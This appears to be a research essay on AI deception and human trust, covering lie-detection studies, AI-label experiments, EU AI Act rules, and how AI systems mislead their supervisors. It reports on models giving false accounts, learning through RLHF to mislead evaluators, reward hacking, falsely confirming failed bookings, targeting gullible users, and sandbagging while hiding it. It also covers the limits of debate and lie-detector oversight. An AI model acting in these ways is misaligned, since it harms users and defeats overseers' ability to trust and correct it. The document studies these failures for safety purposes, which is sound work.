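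We can't tell from the July incident alone how common such behaviour is. But unlike Washoe's "water bird", which had to be interpreted before it counted as evidence of language, the false accounts and the messages to the maintainer existed whatever the model meant by them. No trainer had prompted the deception either. AISI's follow-up provided the repeated trials and comparisons between models that the ape researchers lacked. The finding that Mythos 5 acted against its own answers seems solid, at least in simulated cyber-security tasks. The explanation by motivated reasoning is much more doubtful, since it relies on the reasons the model wrote down, which may not have caused its behaviour.

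The objection also applies to any claim that the propensity to deceive rises or falls with capability. All these comparisons are between finished products, which differ in capability, safety training and how readily they recognise a test. A proper control would compare versions of one model that differ in capability but have had the same safety training, in situations that none of them can distinguish from real use. Without such a test, we can't infer the effect of greater capability alone from OpenAI's rise from 0% to 32% or Anthropic's fall from 60% to 0%.

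## Lie detection and the grounds of human trust

Some AI systems sometimes deceive people, so it matters whether people can detect it. The argument's third premise is that people do not get better at noticing and resisting influence as whoever is influencing them becomes more skilled. Decades of research on how well people detect each other's lies provide a baseline.

### How well people detect lies

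*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether strangers were lying. They were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would usually have given 50%. They correctly judged 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. Humans had a similar average score, 53%, in AISI's guessing study.

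They accepted 61% of truths and 53% of lies, so their acceptance of a statement had a likelihood ratio of 0.61 / 0.53 = 1.15. If half of the statements were true, only about 54% of those they accepted would be true.

Being more suspicious doesn't solve this. In studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to reject more truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the groups differed mainly in how readily they called something a lie, not in how well they could tell lies from truths.

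People were worst at detecting lies when they watched the speaker on video without sound. They were about as accurate with transcripts as with sound recordings or video with sound, so Maria probably loses little by typing to an assistant whose face she can't see. According to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). Maria may lose this cue, because a language model that writes fluently will rarely give that impression, whether or not what it writes is true.

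The 54% figure measures only part of people's defences against deception, because Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges knew the speaker or had systematic aids. In ordinary life people can also look things up, ask a friend or wait to see what happens.

### Default belief and vigilance

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that the possibility of a lie usually doesn't occur to them. He thinks this is good on the whole, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time.

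The numbers support him. Suppose that 95 of every 100 statements Maria hears are honest. If she believes all of them, she is right 95 times. If she judges each one as well as the people in Bond and DePaulo's studies did, she is right only about 60 times (95 × 0.61 + 5 × 0.47). Believing everything is more accurate as long as more than about 55% of the statements are honest. But its accuracy depends entirely on how honest the speakers are, and it gives her no protection against someone who lies to her often.

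Street explains the same tendency to believe others as a sensible guess. When a statement offers few useful clues, people fall back on what they know about the situation, for example that salespeople often lie. On this account, people who had read about deceptive AI might become wary of an assistant before it did anything odd. Levine's theory gives less reason to expect that, unless the reading alone triggered suspicion.

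*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément, Mercier and colleagues, 2010) rejects the idea of default belief. It argues that people guard against being misled all the time, mostly without being aware of it. Speakers often stand to gain by misleading their listeners. If listeners believed everything, they could lose so much that listening would not be worthwhile, yet people communicate constantly. The paper compares this vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but still keep half an eye on them. It also points out that someone who became vigilant only when circumstances called for it would already have to be watching to notice those circumstances.

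Much of the experimental support for default belief came from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. In one experiment, his team showed people sentences about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true, as if they had believed them on first reading. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used sentences that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

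This reply is convincing about automatic belief, but the two sides disagree less about lie detection. Sperber and colleagues accept that people are bad at spotting liars from their behaviour. They think people instead protect themselves by judging the source and checking whether the content is plausible.

### Checks that a speaker can foresee

A listener trusts a source only if she thinks it is both competent and well-meaning. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before and who seem kind. Listeners also check what the source says, which takes little effort beyond understanding it, because making sense of a statement brings related beliefs to mind. If the statement clashes with those beliefs, the listener has to doubt either them or the speaker.

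Sperber and colleagues notice that this second check also gives a speaker a way to persuade. In one of their examples, Andy says that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, but expects Andy to disagree if she says so. Instead, she remarks that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately, and lets Andy draw the conclusion himself. Barbara is sincere, but someone who knew that Steve was visiting a sick aunt could have made the same remark to mislead Andy.

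A speaker that knows what its listener believes can choose falsehoods that fit those beliefs. Suppose Maria thinks that good professionals charge more. The assistant can tell her that the fund's high fee pays for better research, which contradicts nothing she knows. If she once lost money in a fund, the assistant will avoid telling her that this one can't fall. Checking claims against what she knows still limits what the assistant can say, and would limit it more if she knew more about funds, but it no longer separates true claims from false ones.

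Her judgement of the source isn't much better. Three years of correct tax advice show that the assistant is competent, but not whether it puts her interests first when the bank has something to sell. It can also seem well-meaning while giving up little, as when it advised her against the bank's credit card.

A check can work even when the speaker sees it coming, as long as the speaker can't influence the result. If the assistant knows that Maria will look up the fee in the fund's published documents, that only gives it a reason to tell her the truth. She can also check at random. If she rolls a ten-sided die for each claim and verifies the claim when she rolls a one, an assistant that makes 20 false claims has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of being caught at least once, however well it knows her habits. Checking only works for claims that somebody can verify, which excludes a forecast of what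 a fund will do over the next 20 years.

### When being convinced is no longer evidence

In the earlier example, Maria's being convinced was no evidence at all, because the machine convinced her equally often of true and false claims. It is hardly any evidence even if the two rates are merely close. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a speaker convinces her of 90% of its true claims and 20% of its false ones. Once she is convinced,

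P(true | convinced) = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20) = 82%.

Suppose another speaker convinces her of 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones. The same calculation gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%.

The two speakers might also be honest more often than not, which changes the chance that a claim is true before she hears the case for it:

| Chance that the claim is true beforehand | After the first speaker convinces her (90% and 20%) | After the second speaker convinces her (95% and 90%) |
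|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 51% |
| 80% | 95% | 81% |
| 95% | 99% | 95% |

If the second speaker tells the truth 95% of the time, Maria is right to believe most of what it tells her. But her confidence should come entirely from its honesty, because finding its case convincing adds less than half a percentage point. (Failing to be convinced would still mean something. At even odds, it would lower the chance that the claim was true to 33%. But the second speaker leaves her unconvinced by only about one claim in 13.)

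The argument about trust has three premises:

1. A listener's being convinced is evidence for a claim only to the extent that true claims convince her more often than false ones.
2. A speaker that knows well enough what she believes and what she can check can make its false claims almost as convincing as its true ones.
3. She has no other way to tell that speaker's true claims from its false ones.

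Conclusion: her being convinced by that speaker tells her almost nothing about whether a claim is true.

The first premise is Bayes' rule. The second is an empirical claim, and nobody has measured the two rates for an AI that tailors lies to someone it knows well. In the contests with debaters, listeners failed to notice inaccuracy, which suggests that the rates can already be close in a short conversation, although those false claims were not tailored lies. Truth still has a lasting advantage, because a liar has to keep the lie consistent with whatever the listener later finds out, and a true claim already fits. Sperber and colleagues mention that true information is generally easier for a speaker to manage. That advantage would shrink if the speaker had a complete record of what it had told the listener.

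### A record of honesty

One objection to the third premise is that people often trust a speaker because of its record. Suppose Maria has checked 200 of the assistant's claims, chosen at random, and all were true. She can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of its claims of that kind are false. She has good reason to believe its next such claim even if she can't judge the case for it, much as people believe a doctor whose reasoning they can't follow.

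This objection holds where the record is representative, and AI could have an advantage over human advisers in this respect. A human adviser's clients rarely share their experiences with each other, but a million customers of one assistant could pool their checks. If 10,000 random checks found nothing false, the limit would fall to 0.03%. But this works only if the assistant treats the people who check the same way as everyone else, and a system that models people well might be able to guess who they are.

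A record also covers only the kinds of claims that people have been able to check. An assistant could be accurate about fees and tax deadlines yet mislead Maria about which risks suit her, a question on which nobody will ever prove it wrong. It could also behave well until one decision matters far more than the others. The company may also replace the underlying model while keeping the assistant's name and manner. Successive Anthropic models behaved so differently in AISI's simulated cyber-security challenges that a good record for one version would have been poor evidence about another.

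### Distrust and excessive suspicion

Maria could stop believing the assistant. If 95 of every 100 pieces of its advice are true and useful, she would avoid five mistakes and lose 95 benefits. She would be better off only if an average mistake harms her more than 19 times as much as an average piece of good advice helps her. That may well be true when she is investing her inheritance, but probably not when she asks how to fill in a form. Society as a whole would lose even more. In *When to believe lies*, Levine imagines a world in which honesty is not the default, and expects that its people would get bogged down trying to assess every piece of information they received.

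A suspicious listener may also learn nothing from an honest speaker. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* summarises simulations in which a buyer pretends to want the item it likes less, to mislead the seller. A seller that can model this trick ignores the buyer's behaviour. The trick then fails, but the seller also loses whatever it could have learned from that behaviour.

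In related simulations, agents with more levels of theory of mind were better at detecting bluffs but also saw intentions behind random or harmless behaviour. Alon calls this overmentalisation and likens it to paranoia. Maria would be overmentalising if, after learning why a bank's assistant might criticise the bank's own credit card, she took every candid remark as part of a scheme. An honest assistant would then have no way to show her that it was honest. These results come from programs playing simple games, and people may be better at dropping a suspicion that proves unfounded. Alon designed the anomaly defence partly to avoid this problem, though it too raised many false alarms.

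### Labels and warnings

Warning people that a message comes from AI may make them like it less without making it less persuasive. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes several experiments in which people thought less of a message once they knew that AI had written it. In one, people liked vaccine messages less when the label named an AI instead of a health authority. But how people rate a message is a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

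In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured how much a message changed people's opinions when it was labelled as written by AI. In July 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval from about −1.7 to 2.0).

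A label has just as little effect on a live conversation, but also showing people the chatbot's instructions has a large effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent label, in the EU's design for AI-generated content, before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

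| What people saw | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group, including the group with no label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of the people who saw no label thought that AI had written the message. The label in that experiment told most readers something new, and it still made no difference. Apparently people see a hidden purpose, but not an AI author, as a reason to doubt an argument.

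Halving the effect is impressive, but it isn't clear that it made people's beliefs more accurate. Suppose a warning halves both of the rates in the Bayes example. The first speaker now convinces Maria of 45% of its true claims and 10% of its false ones, and the second convinces her of 47.5% and 45%. She believes fewer falsehoods but also fewer truths. The likelihood ratios are still 4.5 and 1.06, so her being convinced is no better evidence that a claim is true than it was before. To improve on this, a warning has to make people examine the claims. People who had read the instructions reported arguing back more in their own minds, which is some sign that they did. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far opinions moved, which doesn't show whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad.

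The warning might also work less well outside an experiment, because people could get used to it. But participants had to stay for at least two exchanges, and in real life some people would read the warning and leave at once, which would protect them completely.

### Checking with another source

An independent check can restore what Maria has lost. Suppose a second AI approves 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with hers. If the second speaker has convinced her and the checker approves, the likelihood ratios multiply:

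(0.95 / 0.90) × (0.90 / 0.20) = 4.75.

If the claim started at even odds, it is now 83% likely to be true, about as likely as when the first speaker convinced her without a checker. But if the checker is a copy of the model it is checking and accepts the same claims as she does, the figure stays at 51%. With two assistants from different companies, the figure would be somewhere in between, because they are trained on much of the same text and may share some errors.

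Early language models were poor lie detectors. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* reports that people judged 59% to 64% of statements honest, depending on the conditions, while the models judged 67% to 99% honest. Like Levine's trusting listener, GPT-4 didn't flag possible deception unless someone asked it to assess whether a statement was true.

Newer models do better with training. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to detect deception in Avalon, a game in which two of five players secretly try to sabotage the group's missions and the others try to identify them. On 25 games held out from training, the best version beat GPT-5.6 Sol and two other leading models and matched Claude Opus 5.5. On 20 games played by humans, all the trained versions did better than the untrained one.

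Avalon is an easier setting than a bank, though. The detector is told that exactly two players are deceiving the others and which missions failed, while Maria's checker would not be told whether anyone was deceiving her. AI models also wrote most of the game's dialogue, following tactics the researchers assigned, so the deceivers were not adapting to the detector. A real deceiver that could test its lies on the same checker beforehand would use only those that passed. A deceiver can learn to sound honest but can't change the published fee, so a checker that looks up the fee is more useful to Maria than one that tries to judge whether the assistant sounds honest.

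### The European Union's rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting how people behave. The ban covers a practice only if it meets several conditions, including that it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. National authorities can fine offenders up to €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* dates the formal start of enforcement to August 2026.

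The harm condition could permit a good deal of influence. If the assistant talks Maria into a fund that costs her an extra €500 a year, a regulator might not consider that significant harm. If it does the same to a million customers, they lose €500 million a year in total, but each has only a small complaint. A regulator would also have to discover that the assistant had used a deceptive technique the customers had not noticed.

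The disclosure rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context, according to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, though systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An amendment to the Act that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept the August date for these duties, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

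Article 50's chatbot rule gives people a right to know what they are talking to, and it discourages companies from instructing their models to pass as human. Judging by the labelling experiments, it will do little to reduce persuasion. Maria already knows that the bank's assistant is an AI. She would gain more from knowing that the bank has told it to favour certain funds, but the rule doesn't require the bank to tell her that.

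Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a better model in the EU's separate regulation on political advertising, which doesn't cover chatbots. It requires advertisers to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain the main criteria. A similar rule for persuasive AI would make companies disclose the AI's purpose and instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because a company could misreport them. Even an honest disclosure would leave out whatever the company doesn't know. For example, a bank could publish every instruction it had given its assistant and still be unaware that training had taught the assistant to flatter customers.

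## Supervisors of AI as targets of manipulation

An AI system can also mislead the people who train, test and approve it. Suppose the bank employs Daniel to rate the assistant's answers and help decide whether a new version is ready for customers. Maria loses money if the assistant misleads her, but if it misleads Daniel, the bank trains it on his mistaken ratings and then releases it to a million people. Daniel knows more about funds than Maria, and his job is to look for mistakes. But he has only a few minutes for each answer, and AI is already more persuasive than champion debaters, so skill with arguments may not protect him.

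### How training can reward misleading answers

Developers want to reward a model for being right, but checking every answer thoroughly is too expensive, so they often reward it for answers that people approve of. People are too slow to rate millions of answers, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would approve of. The reward model learns people's mistakes along with their good judgement.

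The share of answers that Daniel approves is

approval = share right × approval of right answers + share wrong × approval of wrong answers.

Suppose the assistant is right half the time, and Daniel approves 80% of its right answers and 41% of its wrong ones. He then approves 60.5% of all its answers. The assistant could raise that to about 72.6% by being right 81% of the time. It could reach the same rate while still being right only half the time, by making its wrong answers convincing enough that he approves 65.1% of them. Both routes earn the same reward, so training favours whichever is easier to learn, even if the assistant has no plan to deceive Daniel.

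The figures of 41% and 65.1% come from an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (the 80% is invented). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two small models to test whether standard training on human feedback (RLHF) has this effect. One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

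| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training | Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

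Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, people misjudged more than half of the answers. People spent at least as long on each answer as before, so they had not become careless. The trained models gave more consistent arguments and better-looking evidence for wrong answers, and some of that evidence was invented. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for answers that were actually correct, its wrong answers misled people far less.

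A later check casts doubt on how much of this misleading behaviour ordinary training would cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code had cut the stories so short during training that about 87% of the questions were probably unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories. When a model cannot find the right answer and its reward model could not recognise it, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

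Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while getting worse at the task. That pattern is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. It did not return when they cut the stories short again, although the model then learned very little. The original code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations.

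The human evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but from models whose training had flaws that a developer would try to avoid. The figures in the table are therefore probably too high for ordinary training. The check also suggests that the problem should be worst when whoever gives the reward can't tell right from wrong answers. A developer can easily give a reward model all the relevant information, but may have no way to show Daniel what he would need to judge an answer he can't evaluate on his own.

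*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the mechanism is real. (RLAIF is training on feedback from an AI instead of from people.) A Google Gemini model was trained on hard mathematics problems, while a weaker Gemini model, acting as judge, read each solution and decided whether to reward it. The stronger model's accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, while its rewards kept rising. The judge itself never changed, but its verdicts became steadily less accurate as the solutions changed.

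### Learning whom to mislead

A model that learns from its users' ratings can often infer something about each user from the conversation, so it can learn to treat users differently depending on whether it can sway them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. There were four settings:

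- Therapy: users wanted support for a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage it.
- Booking: the booking system failed, but users couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through.
- Advice: users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- Politics: users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree, however extreme the opinions were.

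At first, the model behaved well in almost all of these situations, but it changed within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic, so that only 2% of the users tended to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and give them that encouragement, while it gave the others sensible advice.

This makes Daniel's job much harder. If he reads 50 conversations chosen at random, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none involves a vulnerable user. He would have to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and then notice that something was wrong with it. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to reveal the problem, since in the 2% case the trained model scored the same as before training.

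Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that worked only in part. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting, subtler manipulation replaced the lies.

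No real person took part, and the simulated users rewarded manipulation by design. The background text also hinted at which users were gullible, though the result held when Williams and colleagues removed these hints. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to single people out, but it can't show how often real ratings would teach it to. Even so, Chandna and colleagues, who are so doubtful about the evidence on paid evaluators, accept that training on users' ratings has already led commercial systems to mislead people. (Carroll worked on both studies.)

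Paid evaluators have a protection that users lack, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and can learn only what works on evaluators in general. Daniel loses this protection if he rates the assistant by chatting with it, because his questions reveal what he knows and cares about. An assistant that was good at reading people could infer more from these clues.

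### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems by debating in front of them. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a misleading argument, because the other debater has an incentive to point it out.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the story and the judges did not. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. These were the shares of questions that judges got right:

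| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive models made the AI judge less accurate when it heard a single adviser, but more accurate when it heard two debaters, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. If that held in general, superhuman persuasion would be less of a threat to overseers who always heard both sides.

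Debate depends on truth being easier to defend than falsehood. Training rewards winning, so it favours honest answers only if a debater defending the truth beats an equally skilled opponent more than half the time. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a program helped the honest side by marking which quotations came from the story being debated. They point out that without this program, a debater defending the wrong answer could have made up a different story.

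Rhetorical tricks can reduce the advantage of the truthful side in a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used padding, jargon, faulty logic or a slanted framing early on. These tricks moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether its suspect was guilty or innocent.

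The effect might be smaller for tricks in general, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges, and larger for a model that had practised on people. They also never let both sides use tricks in the same debate, where the effects might cancel out. But the side with the better evidence has less need of tricks, so in practice tricks may help false claims more often than true ones.

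An 8.6-point shift matters more when truth starts with a smaller advantage. The 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment would fall to about 79%, so judges would still usually be right. Newer experiments, in which judges had less help from verified quotations, have found much smaller advantages. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no clear difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Subtracting 8.6 points from 57.6% gives 49%, so a liar who used tricks against an opponent who didn't would win about half the time. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different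 questions.

The 57.6% is also uncertain because each experiment had only about 100 people. The true figure could be anywhere from about 48% to 67%, so debate may have done little more than cancel out the false beliefs. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but the increase on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, supports the main result. In that study, debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

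Weaker AI judges benefited less reliably. In one of Carro and colleagues' set-ups, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Carro and colleagues also point out that earlier studies found the clearest benefits when debaters had information the judge lacked. When the judge could already see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of debate's success may therefore come from delivering evidence, which would not help Daniel if he had all the documents but couldn't follow the reasoning.

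Unlike the debaters in all these experiments, those of Kenton and colleagues were trained against the judge. In the second half of their study, a critic argued that each of the solver's mathematical solutions was wrong, and it earned whatever reward the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then held up instead of declining. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

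This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to at most 150 words. Without a limit, its criticisms kept getting longer, and it won almost every time, whether the solution was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. The AI that out-persuaded debaters also lost its lead when it had to write less and more slowly. But some true objections take more than 150 words to explain, so a critic under this limit can't fully explain them.

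### Who vouches for an AI assistant

A simpler arrangement is to give Daniel his own AI assistant, which reads each answer and tells him what is wrong with it. He then has to decide whether to believe the second AI, which could also be mistaken or misleading.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as critic, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only from the model that proposed the solution. The critic helped mostly by making the judge less likely to accept wrong solutions, the error that Wen and colleagues' evaluators made. A single criticism worked as well as a longer exchange. In the other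 two pairs, the critic made no difference.

The pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just noting it. In the pairs that failed, the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues treat these two conditions as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. The conditions also failed together, so it isn't clear how much each one matters.

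The first condition is a problem for Daniel because an assistant helps him only if it spots errors he would miss, and he can't check those verdicts against his own judgment. He could test it on answers that experts have already checked, but a good record there may not carry over to harder questions, just as Maria can't infer much about advice on funds from her experience with tax advice.

The second condition suggests a solution. If a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, Daniel can run the program on that input, so he doesn't have to trust the critic. But like Maria's checks on the assistant, this works only for claims that somebody can verify.

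Asking several assistants helps less than one might expect. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. If their mistakes were independent, three judges as accurate as the best one would be right about 97% of the time by majority vote. The panels gained almost nothing because the best judges mostly made the same mistakes.

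In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting after a debate raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, while no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. When similar AI judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. The opposite happened when the judges were different models. The bank would therefore do better to give Daniel a few colleagues and assistants from different companies than to give him more copies of one assistant.

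### Lie detectors

Debate and AI assistants still leave the decision to a judge who can be swayed by arguments. A lie detector could avoid this problem by looking for signs of lying inside the model, whatever the model says.

To test a lie detector, researchers need models that they know to be lying, and these are hard to create. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might say it by reflex without believing anything. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study for AISI published in June, examined seven existing families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

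Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. In one kind, the model treated the user as a woman. It used feminine word endings when it translated her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender if she asked. In another, the model deliberately did badly on mathematics questions asked in English. The researchers kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked that some of the models acted on it in new situations. The models with a belief about gender did so in 60% to 78% of cases, and those trained to do badly in mathematics planned to underperform in 94%.

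The study compared four detectors. Two were probes, small programs that learn to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. One probe used the activity while the model gave its answer, and the other used the activity while it replied to the question "did you lie?" The third detector asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions afterwards and checked for unusual patterns in how likely the model was to answer yes. The fourth was another AI that read the model's reasoning and answer.

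Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: lies that the detector catches and honest answers that it clears. Guessing scores 0.50. These are the median scores for the first three detectors:

| Detector | Models instructed to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The researchers set these detectors to flag 1% of ordinary answers. If that rate held here, a score of 0.65 would mean catching 31% of lies, and 0.52 would mean catching 5%. Part of the drop comes from the threshold they chose. Given one lie and one honest answer, the first probe still rated the lie as more suspicious about 75% of the time, the same as the second. A better threshold might therefore recover some of the loss, but an overseer would have to find it without knowing which answers were lies.

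The AI that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. This problem is hard to avoid because proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies they already have some way of detecting.

Encouragingly, across 31 models that were following instructions to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. Nobody knows whether this is also true of lies that come from training. None of the 13 models had been trained against a detector, so the detectors could do worse on a model that had been.

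Cooney and colleagues think it is still plausible that detectors can be one useful tool among several. But they think current methods are far from producing a detector that could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has that goal" with at least 95% confidence.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss much of what could mislead Daniel. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their programming model, and it did little better than guessing, although it had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. A model that has learned which answers win approval may not believe those answers are false. The assistant that praises everyone's plan can therefore deceive people without saying anything it believes is false, so someone still has to check whether the plan is any good.

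### How developers test for manipulation

The leading AI companies disagree about whether persuasive power needs a formal limit. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its framework for managing severe risks. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company calls the threshold exploratory and kept it when revising the framework in April 2026.

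Google DeepMind (2026) describes tests that use human participants. Researchers first measure people's attitudes and then randomly divide them into three groups. One group has no AI, one talks to a model that isn't explicitly instructed to steer them, and one talks to a model that is. Afterwards the researchers measure attitudes again, see what people do, and tell them what the study was about. They measure the model's capability to manipulate people separately from its propensity to do so.

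In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had no threshold for persuasion either. Anthropic said nobody yet understood the ability well enough to make commitments about it.

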